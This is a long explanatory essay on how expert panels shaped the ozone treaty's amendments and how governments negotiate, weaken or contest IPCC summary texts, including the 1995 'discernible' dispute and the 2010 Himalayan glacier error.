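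According to UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), 136 scientists from 25 countries took part in the scientific work. Of these, 87 prepared the report and 78 reviewed it, so 29 must have done both. Watson and Daniel Albritton of NOAA chaired the work on behalf of the United States. They had to report that the models used for the treaty's forecasts had left out the ozone-destroying reactions that were taking place on the surface of polar clouds over Antarctica. Future losses could therefore be larger than the negotiators had assumed.

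The scientists also gave governments a new way to judge the controls, by how much chlorine they would leave in the air. The air contained about 3 parts per billion, and this would at least double or triple in the next century even if every country obeyed the Protocol. The Antarctic ozone hole seemed to have begun when the level was only 1.5 to 2 parts per billion. A 50% cut in new CFCs would not close the hole, because chlorine would continue to build up. To close it, governments would have to end CFCs, halons and two solvents that the treaty had left out, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.

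UNEP set out five options for the parties:

1. Keep the Protocol as it was.
2. End CFCs but leave methyl chloroform uncontrolled.
3. End CFCs and freeze methyl chloroform.
4. End CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.
5. Do the same as in option 4, but use fewer and less harmful substitutes.

The substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. Options 2 to 4 assumed that HCFCs would replace half of the CFCs and have an average ozone depletion potential of 0.05, compared with 1 for CFC-11. If they replaced CFCs kilogram for kilogram, they would do about 2.5% as much damage as the original CFCs (0.5 × 0.05). Option 5 assumed that they would replace a fifth of the CFCs and have a potential of 0.02, which lowers the figure to 0.4% on the same basis. The choice of substitutes mattered, but much less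 than the decision to end CFCs.

These options were easier to negotiate over than the Würzburg scenarios, whose results depended on how fast CFC use would grow in developing countries. That growth matters much less under a worldwide phase-out. The parties' working group met in Nairobi in August 1989 to combine the reports and recommend amendments.

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and methyl chloroform by 2005. The agreement included ten CFCs that the Protocol had not previously covered, and it exempted essential uses of halons. The result was close to option 4, with a later date for one solvent. The parties adopted only a non-binding resolution on HCFCs. The decision came 20 months after the working group had set up the panels.

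Developing countries kept their ten-year delay and obtained a fund to help pay for the change. It began with $160 million for three years and could rise to $240 million if China and India joined, as both later did. The economics panel had warned that poorer countries were less able to bear the cost. It had also concluded, by expert judgment rather than calculation, that the benefits of protecting ozone were "undoubtedly much greater" than the costs, though it admitted that putting a monetary value on the benefits was hard, if not impossible. Governments still had to decide who should pay.

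### Three later rounds

The parties continued to tighten the treaty through the 1990s. The dates in this table are for developed countries unless otherwise noted. Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops.

| Meeting | What the panels had found | What the parties decided |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Ozone was falling in spring and summer as well as in winter. Industry could end nearly all CFC use by about 1997. | End halons by 1994 and CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996. Limit HCFCs and end them by 2030. Freeze methyl bromide from 1995. |
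| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide was about 60% as harmful as CFC-11 per kilogram, and cutting it would reduce future losses. | End methyl bromide by 2010. Freeze it in developing countries from 2002. |
| Montreal, 1997 | Alternatives to methyl bromide existed or were close for most uses. | End methyl bromide by 2005, and by 2015 in developing countries. License trade in controlled chemicals. |

In 1997, governments brought the phase-out date for methyl bromide forward by five years. The science panel published no full assessment between 1994 and 1998, so the decision was based more on new advice about alternatives than on new atmospheric science.

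### What the technology panel added

A minister who accepted the science could still ask whether hospitals and food stores would have working refrigerators if CFCs were phased out. Without the technology panel, the companies that sold CFCs would have been the best-informed source on this. In 1989 a group of 110 experts from 22 countries assessed each use of CFCs separately. Foams accounted for about a quarter of the controlled CFCs, and their makers could nearly stop using them by 1995 if HCFCs became available. Solvents accounted for 16%, and users could replace all of that by 2000, in many cases by cleaning with water or changing a process so it needed no cleaning.

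Refrigeration and air conditioning took another quarter. New designs were possible in many cases, but replacing existing equipment could take 15 to 20 years. Cars were a particular problem because those with the old air conditioning would still be on the road after 2000. The experts knew of no equal substitute for halons, but they thought users could halve consumption by 1997 if they kept halons for essential purposes. Overall, they judged it feasible to cut CFCs by 95 to 98% by 2000. Because the panel assessed these uses separately, a government could no longer cite the difficulty of replacing car air conditioners as a reason to keep using CFCs in foam.

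Industry experts sit on the panel, and their employers may profit from its advice. Companies have reason to exaggerate how hard it is to replace a chemical they use, or the need for a substitute they sell. The 1989 advice gave some cause for suspicion. The panel called HCFCs essential for early cuts and expected them to take up to 30% of the market. Several large chemical companies had already begun to build plants for HCFCs and related substitutes, although the final toxicity results were at least two years away. The parties later had to phase out HCFCs as well.

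Other parts of the same forecast suggest that the chemical industry had not captured the panel. The panel expected 60% of former CFC demand to shift to different products and processes, which would earn the makers of fluorinated gases nothing. If the panel's timetable was wrong, it erred toward caution, since the parties at Copenhagen brought the end of CFCs forward to 1996. Edward Parson, the historian of ozone protection, largely credits these committees for the speed of the change, because engineers from rival firms solved problems together and took the solutions back to their employers. I can think of no group without industry members that could have done this, so the practical safeguard is to mix users, competing producers and independent experts on each committee.

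The panel's neutrality was still an issue in July 2026, when delegates discussed its advice on refrigerants. Ashley Woodcock replied for the panel that its advice was always policy-neutral, according to a meeting record of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. He added that regulators' decisions and delays could affect which alternatives were available.

### Methyl bromide and the limits of expert advice

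The parties allowed exemptions from the 2005 phase-out of methyl bromide for "critical" uses. A government had to show that its growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market. A committee of the technology panel judged each request, but much of the committee's information came from the government making it. Whether an alternative is economically feasible depends on local soils, pests and prices, so a method that worked for strawberry growers in Spain was not necessarily feasible for those in California.

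The United States asked for a large exemption. The parties failed to agree on it in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Montreal the next March. There they allowed American users about 35% of the country's 1991 level for 2005, with new production and imports capped at 30% of the 1991 level. The treaty had already capped new supply at 30% since 2003, so the 2005 phase-out brought no further cut in that cap for the United States.

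The two sides argued over who should bear the cost of phasing out methyl bromide, and neither needed to dispute that it destroyed ozone. Expert advice had little influence on a large party with a well-organised farm lobby. But the exemptions shrank over the following decade, which suggests that having to reapply with evidence put some pressure on users. The committee was still assessing requests in 2024. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties limited the committee's regular reports to one every two years. The phase-out has never covered fumigation of goods for quarantine or before shipment.

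### The unexpected CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for uses such as foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount in the air had fallen only about half as fast as before. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and that old foams and refrigerators could not explain the rise, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

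A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to locate part of the source. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest because the network had too few stations near other possible sources.

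In November 2018, six months after the first paper, the parties asked the science and technology panels for special reports on the emissions and their likely causes instead of waiting for the next four-year review. China inspected foam makers and chemical plants but reported finding only small illegal producers, whose known output was far below the measured amount. Even so, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, with much of the fall in eastern China.

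The system worked quickly once scientists had published the evidence, but the new emissions had gone undetected for several years. Researchers running a monitoring network found them, rather than an assessment panel. The panels were useful because governments already had a body that could examine an accusation against one of them. China did not have to accept the word of an American agency alone, and other countries had a a source besides China's own figures.

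A similar gap has since opened for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product. In 2025 the parties argued over differences between measured and reported emissions, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the talks. At Kigali in November 2026 they asked the science panel for more analysis of HFC-23 and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily. But the Ozone Secretariat reported that they could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations in regions that have few, mainly in the global South. Another illegal source in those regions could therefore go unnoticed for years.

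### The 2022 and 2026 assessments

The 2022 assessment confirmed that the ozone layer was recovering. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if governments kept their current policies (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). It also showed that manufacturers using some chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products, were releasing more of them than expected (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026).

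The treaty exempts feedstocks because its drafters assumed that factories would lose only about 0.5% of them. Reimann, Western and colleagues challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they estimate that losses are now about 3.6%, that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that at current rates the ozone layer in the middle latitudes could recover about seven years later than it otherwise would. The parties had postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, before this study appeared (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

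Governments can also limit the panels by not asking them a question. In July 2026 Lesotho presented a draft request for more information on nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's controls, then immediately withdrew the request. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates argued over it anyway, and that some said the gas lay outside the treaty's scope. The science panel can discuss nitrous oxide in its own assessments, but without a request the technology panel has less reason to work out what controls would cost.

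The four co-chairs of the 2026 assessment work for NASA, NOAA, a British university and the University of Rwanda. NOAA's timetable lists first drafts in April 2025 and two rounds of outside review. Journals had to accept every cited paper by 1 June 2026. The panel met in Geneva from 20 to 24 July to review the executive summary, which was due in September, before the parties met in Kigali. NOAA has published the summary, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

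## How governments approve IPCC summaries line by line

Governments have been the IPCC's members since its founding in 1988, and within a few years they had to agree on every sentence of its summaries. The scientists on the ozone panel, by contrast, settle the wording of their own executive summary.

### Why governments wanted their own panel

WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental body, convened the Villach conference in 1985. In *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, Franz (1997) found that the scientific conclusions had not changed significantly, but that an international group was now stating them, stressing certain facts more than before and calling for urgent action. Others who wanted action then cited Villach, partly because it was useful to have an international group behind them.

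In 1986 the three sponsors set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each named two experts to it. Six people could agree quickly, but governments had little reason to feel the group spoke for them. According to Skodvin's *Origin and Design*, one close observer compared its members to private consultants to the heads of the three organisations. The US Department of Energy had already rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. Other American agencies took the threat more seriously, and as a compromise the United States proposed an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. In May 1987 WMO's executive council asked for one.

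Benedick, the American ozone negotiator, remembered recommending a similar body that summer, so the idea was probably not his alone. He also remembered that some officials in the Reagan administration who usually opposed environmental measures liked the plan because they expected it to give governments "more control over the science". Environmental groups feared that politics would distort the results. Benedick expected most scientists to resist pressure and governments to respect a larger and more diverse group.

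Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, had another reason for involving governments. When the American climate scientist Stephen Schneider doubted that one more assessment was worth the effort, Bolin answered that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments unless their own scientists and policymakers had taken part. The same design could therefore help those who wanted more countries to believe the science as well as those who wanted to restrain it.

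Line-by-line approval developed gradually. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024) describes a three-day meeting in 1990 on the first summary of the physical science. Delegates from 35 countries attended, along with environmental groups and oil and coal industry representatives, who could also suggest wording. Participants found the meeting collegial. Bolin then tried to get a full session of governments to approve a combined summary of all three working groups, which covered the physical science, the impacts and the possible responses. That session ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

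The rules adopted afterwards called for consensus and let governments put differing views on record. By 1993 they also required "line-by-line approval". At one early session John Houghton, co-chair of the science group, presented a 40-page draft, and delegates contested every line. The authors eventually published that draft as a technical summary and submitted the shorter executive summary for approval instead.

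### From the outline to the final draft

Governments set a timeline for each report they commission. Officials and researchers then meet to draft an outline, with chapter titles and a few bullet points for each. Governments go through the outline before they agree to it. De Pryck, who observed IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, writes in *Governmental Approval* that delegates already argue over single terms at this stage. Some have opposed the words "fossil fuel" or a mention of countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement.

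The IPCC's elected Bureau selects the authors from the nominees. It chose 721 people from 2,858 nominations for the assessment cycle of 2015 to 2023, according to Crippa and Bayer (2026) in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*. A government can therefore nominate a sympathetic expert but can't be sure the Bureau will choose that person. Countries with many researchers still supply many of the authors. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India provided 88 of the 237 experts who worked on the 2022 report on mitigation (reducing greenhouse gas emissions).

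The drafts go through three rounds of review:

1. Experts comment on the first draft of the chapters.
2. Experts and governments comment on the second draft and on an early version of the summary.
3. Governments comment on the finished draft of the summary, and the authors revise it before the plenary.

Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment, and in the last cycle there were almost 200,000. A former lead author warns in *Defogging Climate Change Communication* that authors may avoid clear statements after so much criticism, and De Pryck describes the same temptation. From the comments, authors can tell which sentences a government is likely to resist, and can either weaken those sentences in advance or prepare to defend them.

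The co-chairs of each working group choose the authors who will draft its summary, usually two from each chapter. They look for people who can summarise clearly and explain their findings to delegates. Hughes found that the United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of these authors in the last two cycles, and that 14 countries supplied 60%.

### In the plenary

The approval session usually lasts a week, or two weeks if held online. Authors and co-chairs sit on a podium facing the delegates, and everyone can see the proposed changes marked in the text. The chair opens one sentence at a time for discussion, and if nobody asks to speak, the sentence counts as agreed.

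When a few delegations are still unsatisfied, the chair may send them to a "huddle", an informal talk with the authors at the back of the room. For a wider disagreement, the chair sets up a contact group, which meets in its own room. Two government delegates chair it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Some contact groups meet for days. The groups bring any compromise back to the plenary. If they find none, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the sentence.

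Authors decide whether a proposed wording is consistent with the chapters. According to De Pryck, the IPCC would face severe criticism if it accepted a change without their consent. This gives authors considerable power over what governments add, but less over what governments remove, because a summary with one sentence fewer still agrees with the report. Their last resort against a deletion is to threaten to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. They became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

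Every member government may attend a working group's session, so the full Panel cannot change a summary that the session has approved. After governments accept the chapters as a whole, the authors may have to adjust them to match the approved summary, and the IPCC lists these changes in writing. Wording that delegates negotiated can therefore enter the science chapters, but only after the authors have judged it consistent with them. For the synthesis report, which combines the work of all three groups, governments go through the long text section by section in an intermediate procedure called adoption.

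The last stage is short. For the 2022 mitigation summary, it took 18 weeks in a cycle of about eight years. The draft that went to governments was dated 28 November 2021, and the authors finished revising it on 16 March. The plenary opened on 21 March and approved the text on the night of 3 April, two days late. Government involvement may also add time earlier, when delegates argue over the outline or authors answer comments, but the plenary is too short to be the reason the IPCC takes so long.

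### One caption and one headline

A figure in that summary compared the growth of different kinds of renewable energy. Its draft caption read that their share of the electricity market was "generally lower than the share of production capacity given lower capacity factors". A capacity factor is the electricity a plant produces in a year as a share of what it would produce at full power all year.

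The United States asked about an apparent contradiction in the figure, which showed about 700 gigawatts of capacity each for solar panels and onshore wind in 2020 but a market share of 3% for solar and 6% for wind. The American reviewers wrote that if capacity factors were the reason, the authors should say so directly in the caption. The authors added a sentence explaining that, for equal capacity, "wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar PV". This accounts for the difference in market share and would have helped any reader, whichever country had asked for it.

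A more political example is headline statement B.2 in the same summary. Bayer and Crippa (2024) compared three versions of it in a preliminary conference paper, *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations*. The draft described how far improvements in energy efficiency had failed to offset growing emissions from fossil fuels and industry. After the written comments, the IPCC authors toned this down and dropped a reference to changes in land use, and the plenary softened the statement further. These changes could be concessions to governments or corrections of an overstatement. Determining which would require checking each version against the chapters, not just comparing the wordings.

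### What happens to the text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received for comment with the approved texts of all eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. Every summary had grown, by between 17% and 53%.

Most of the politically sensitive passages they examined also grew, but a few shrank sharply or disappeared. The table gives their word counts. Article 2 of the UN climate convention commits governments to preventing dangerous interference with the climate.

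| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 |
| Variation between decades, including the "hiatus" in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
| Box on Article 2 | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
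| International cooperation | Mitigation, 2014 | 677 | 233 |
| Box on Article 2 | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |

The mitigation summary of 2014 also lost three figures that sorted countries' emissions by region or income. Mach and colleagues divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. The ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17 for six summaries, but 0.33 for this one and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, whose approval sessions were both known for political tension. These two summaries' authors may have caused some of the tension by rewriting the drafts so heavily before the sessions that delegates had trouble following the changes.

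One box on Article 2 was kept and expanded while another was dropped, so the subject alone did not decide the outcome. Mach and colleagues think that how the chairs manage a session also matters.

For the 2014 summary on impacts, they classified all 886 revisions by purpose. The summary's authors had made 598 of them before the plenary, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came from the plenary. Scientific rigour made up 18% of the purposes assigned to the earlier revisions, and policy relevance made up 6%. For the plenary revisions, these shares were 10% and 15%. Delegates in the plenary often wanted more examples or a different emphasis.

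These figures are evidence against the claim that governments mainly cut the summaries. But Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary on impacts, and the team classified the changes to it using its own knowledge of why they were made. A word count also cannot show whether a passage became weaker as it grew longer. Gabriel Chan, who worked on the 2014 mitigation report, said in the Inside Climate News article *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* that the study did not test how well the final summaries represent the full reports.

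Bayer and Crippa compared versions of the 2022 mitigation summary and also found large changes before the plenary. They scored the similarity of paragraphs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, by counting the characters that must change to turn one version into the other. Paragraphs in the draft scored an average of 0.51 against the authors' revision and 0.39 against the final text. The scores cover only paragraphs that appeared in all three versions, so they leave out any that the authors or delegates deleted entirely.

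### Whose comments count

The same paper examined which governments try to change the text. Its data covered 135 paragraphs and 42 governments that had commented on the draft. On average, a government made a substantive comment on 23% of the paragraphs. In the simplest model, each additional percentage point of national income from oil raised the probability of a substantive comment on a paragraph by 1.4 percentage points. With more control variables, the effect grew to 6 to 8 points.

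The larger estimates are hard to interpret because one of the added variables, total income from natural resources, includes oil income. The sample also leaves out governments that sent no comments. Small island states such as St Kitts and Nevis also commented often, presumably for the opposite reason. The results cover only written comments, so they show which governments tried to influence the text, but not which ones succeeded or what delegates did in the plenary.

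In their 2026 paper, Crippa and Bayer examined how often government comments succeeded. From 4,954 comments on the same draft, they kept 3,646 that made one substantive point about one part of the text. Research assistants compared the wording before and after review and recorded whether the IPCC authors had accepted each point and whether they had deleted anything. The IPCC authors accepted 31% of the comments, and 8% led to deletions. References in the summary showed which chapters each passage came from, and therefore which authors were responsible for it.

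A comment was more likely to succeed when more of the responsible authors worked in the country that sent it. American and German comments each succeeded 37% of the time and Australian ones 43%. Across countries, the correlation between share of authors and success rate was a weak 0.27, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 9% of the time. Belgium and St Lucia did well with few or no authors.

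The researchers suggest that academics accept their own government's comments because they hope for appointments or for research money in their field. In a survey of 225 IPCC authors, 26% named future appointments among their motives for taking part, and 27% named the chance to shape research funding. The researchers do not think that governments pressure authors, since those who worked for a government or outside research did not favour their own government's comments.

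However, when authors in the survey judged comments with randomly assigned nationalities, they did not favour their own country. Crippa and Bayer reply that in a real review a team decides, so no individual has to answer for the choice, and the team can point to the full report to justify it. A simpler possibility is that a government with several experts on a chapter can ask them, or their colleagues, what is wrong with it before sending comments, which may make its comments better. Four of the 24 authors responsible for the figure on wind and solar worked in the United States, but the American remark about it, which counts as a success in these data, succeeded because it was right.

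Written review may therefore favour countries with many scientists, either because the scientists are loyal to their countries or because those countries send better comments. The plenary gives other countries a chance to respond. Hughes, who used interviews as well as documents, sees it as the place where developing countries can contest a framing that comes largely from authors in rich ones. For example, many authors saw the removal of figures that sorted countries by income as a loss of information, but some delegates thought the figures introduced a classification that could affect their countries' obligations under the next climate treaty.

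### Ownership or veto

In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit that governments had approved its latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". Supporters of line-by-line approval expect delegates to learn the subject by questioning the authors. They also expect governments to find it awkward in climate negotiations to attack text they have already approved.

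Some testimony supports the first benefit. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations on the UN climate convention, said that the IPCC's intergovernmental form had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate. This learning does not necessarily spread far beyond the delegates. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) reports that British members of parliament still underestimate how soon emissions must peak.

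The second benefit is less certain. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on warming of 1.5°C, but had the minutes record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". This was consistent with the rules, under which a government that approves a summary agrees that it reflects the report but does not adopt the findings as its own view. Approval is therefore not yet official uptake of the findings, although it makes denying them later more embarrassing.

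Critics say the procedure gives every government a veto, but in practice some governments can block text more easily than others. A small group of countries dominates the discussion, and De Pryck found that the result depends on the arguments, the delegations' scientific and political resources, and the skill of the people in the room. If a government objects alone, the others can propose recording its dissent in a footnote, and governments dislike being named in the summary. An objection is much harder to overcome when several governments share it and the sentence affects current negotiations. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who worked on the 2014 mitigation report, said that some delegates had to validate text on matters they were negotiating at the time, which "may just have been an impossible task".

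Both descriptions are partly right, because governments have more power to remove a sentence than to insert one that the evidence does not support. In 2013, according to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on cumulative emissions, the total carbon dioxide that people have ever released. Review comments had signalled their opposition in advance. The passage was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval, and it ended up almost twice as long as in the draft. A minister in a sceptical country has good reason to trust such a passage, since governments with a motive to block it let it through. He can conclude very little when a finding is missing from a summary, because the evidence may have been weak or some governments may have kept it out, and he would have to read the chapter to find out which.

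## How governments have blocked, weakened or disowned IPCC findings

Governments that dislike an IPCC finding have tried to soften or delete it at the approval session. They have also tried to replace the people who lead the work, use an error to discredit a whole report, and delay the next one. Some have refused to acknowledge a report in climate negotiations or have stopped taking part in the IPCC's work. The results have varied widely.

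### The word "discernible"

Delegations pressed for changes from the start. In 1990, according to Hughes, the American delegation wanted the text to emphasise uncertainty. The Soviet delegation wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to agriculture, and the Brazilians brought a new study that disputed the draft's account of tropical deforestation.

The best-known dispute over wording took place in Madrid in November 1995, when governments met to approve the science summary of the second assessment. They had to decide whether scientists could already detect a human effect on the climate or only expect one from theory. Benjamin Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had led the work on chapter 8, which dealt with this question. Much of its evidence came from patterns of change. A brighter sun should warm the air at all heights, whereas greenhouse gases should warm the lower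 atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. The measurements more closely matched the greenhouse gas pattern.

Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both large oil exporters, objected that the results were too preliminary. The authors had proposed to call the human influence "appreciable". After a long argument, the meeting settled on an adjective suggested by Bolin, the IPCC's chair: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." The finding stayed in, but the new adjective weakened it, because a discernible influence may be only just large enough to detect, whereas an appreciable one is large enough to matter.

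Santer then revised chapter 8 to reflect review comments and the discussion in Madrid. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, accused the IPCC of removing expressions of doubt. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal*. He listed deleted sentences, including one stating that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

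Santer and about 40 other IPCC scientists replied in the same newspaper that the rules required authors to respond to comments, that scientists had made the changes, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Paul Edwards, a historian, and Stephen Schneider later examined the episode and concluded that the authors had followed the rules. But the rules did not clearly define when a chapter became final, which left the IPCC open to the accusation.

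The finding became official in stages. In July 1996 ministers at the climate talks in Geneva endorsed the second assessment in a declaration, but Saudi Arabia and some other countries objected, and the conference only took note of the declaration. In March 2023 the IPCC's governments approved the statement that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). That December, in Dubai, the parties to the Paris Agreement included the finding in the decision concluding their first global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were among those parties, so it had taken 28 years to reach an official understanding that included the original objectors.

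### Figures and sentences that disappeared

When governments met in Berlin in April 2014, they dropped three figures that grouped countries from the mitigation summary. The objection to grouping countries by income stemmed from the 1992 climate convention, which placed the main obligations on a fixed list of developed countries. Sorting by income instead put China and other fast-growing economies in a group whose emissions had risen steeply since 2000.

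The figures remained in the technical summary and the chapters. Their income categories did not become official, since the Paris Agreement of 2015 refers to developed and developing countries without listing which countries belong to each group. A figure on emissions by region returned to the mitigation summary in 2022.

Disputes over fossil fuels have usually ended with a vaguer sentence or a less prominent place for the information. In March 2023, for example, the Bulletin recorded a dispute over a sentence in the draft synthesis summary that named carbon dioxide and methane, in brackets, as the main greenhouse gases behind the warming. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the bracketed text. The United States preferred to keep it, and New Zealand suggested making clear that carbon dioxide came first. A small group agreed to remove the bracketed text and give the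 exact contribution of each gas in a footnote, where the information was more precise but fewer people would read it.

At the same session, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia blocked this. China opposed a footnote on how much emissions would have to fall by 2035 to give the world an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, but accepted the numbers in a table, which showed cuts of 60% for all greenhouse gases and 65% for carbon dioxide. Nine months later the Dubai decision repeated the 60% figure and called on countries to transition away from fossil fuels in their energy systems. China and Saudi Arabia both joined the consensus on that decision.

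A sentence on energy prices lost more of its meaning. The draft said that electricity from solar panels and wind was now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* reports that, after strong Saudi objections, the sentence was changed to say that keeping "emission-intensive systems" may cost more than changing to low-emission ones in some regions and sectors. The new sentence is consistent with the evidence, so the authors had no strong grounds to refuse it, but a finance minister would learn much less from it. The summary did keep the figures on falling solar and wind costs, and the longer synthesis report kept the direct comparison.

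The removal of a passage on meat is harder to trace. In 2021 scientists leaked a draft from the mitigation report, which included a statement that plant-based diets can reduce emissions by up to 50% compared with the average emission-intensive Western diet. Michael Thomas, who writes a climate newsletter, found that the synthesis summary of March 2023 contained neither this statement nor the draft's mention of "vested interests" among the obstacles to change. But the two texts came from different reports, and the authors had rewritten the text several times in between, so his comparison cannot show who removed the statement.

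Participants' testimony is better evidence. The journalist Ajit Niranjan confirmed many of Thomas's findings with four people who had attended the negotiations. An investigation by Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, found that delegates from Argentina and Brazil had successfully opposed the wording on meat. The published summary recommends "balanced, sustainable healthy diets". The full mitigation report still links diets high in plant protein and low in meat and dairy to lower emissions, but governments left this finding out of the Dubai decision.

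The United States, like oil and meat exporters, sought deletions. It tried to cut references to the shortage of climate finance for poorer countries. India, Bolivia and China wanted a reference to transferring technology to those countries, but the United States kept it out.

The 2023 session ended two days late, which also affected who could object. By Sunday, no African delegate was left in the room and the last South American was leaving. The remaining delegates informally agreed to make further changes only if absolutely necessary, because they thought it unfair to add or remove important information in the others' absence.

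### The replacement of Robert Watson

Watson, who had led the ozone assessments, became chair of the IPCC in 1997. The third assessment, produced under him, concluded in 2001 that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. On 6 February 2001, soon after George W. Bush took office, a lobbyist for ExxonMobil asked the White House in a faxed memo, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published it in April 2002.

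The United States did not nominate Watson for a second term and supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. On 19 April 2002, governments elected him by 76 votes to 49. The memo proves that an oil company wanted Watson out, and the administration then acted as the company had hoped, but this does not establish that the company decided the election. The United States had only one vote, and many developing countries had their own reason to want a chair from a developing country.

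The IPCC's conclusions did not become weaker. The Bush administration had also asked the National Academy of Sciences to check them, and in June 2001 the academy largely agreed with them. In 2007, under Pachauri, the IPCC raised its confidence that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming from "likely" to "very likely" (a probability of more than 90%). Al Gore, who had publicly complained that Pachauri was the candidate of governments that wanted to delay action, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC, and Pachauri accepted it for the panel.

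A chair has limited power over findings that hundreds of authors write and governments approve. The working group co-chairs have more power, and governments compete for these posts too. According to an article published by Aberystwyth University, leaked diplomatic documents revealed how the United States manoeuvred to get its candidate elected co-chair for the reports of 2013 and 2014.

### The Himalayan glacier error

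The 2007 report on impacts contained a serious mistake. Its chapter on Asia said the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner if they kept melting at the current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick could not melt that fast. The claim came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a magazine interview with one glaciologist. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. Delegates had never examined the claim line by line because it was not in the summary for policymakers.

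In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by the geologist V. K. Raina, who saw no sign of abnormal retreat in the Himalayan glaciers. Rajendra Pachauri, the chair of the IPCC, dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its estimate that the glaciers could disappear by 2035 was poorly substantiated. Raina had understated the glaciers' general retreat, but the ministry was right to doubt the date. Pachauri had rejected a government's challenge without checking whether the IPCC's own evidence was sound.

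Opponents treated the mistake as a reason to distrust the rest of the report. The mistake emerged weeks after someone published stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and the two stories reinforced each other. In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted to end American funding for the IPCC, but the measure did not become law.

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, had asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August that the assessment process had been successful overall but needed reform. It recommended, among other things:

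- an executive committee to act between sessions
- a chair who serves for only one assessment
- stronger powers for review editors, so that authors could not ignore serious comments
- stricter handling of sources that had not been through peer review
- a policy on conflicts of interest

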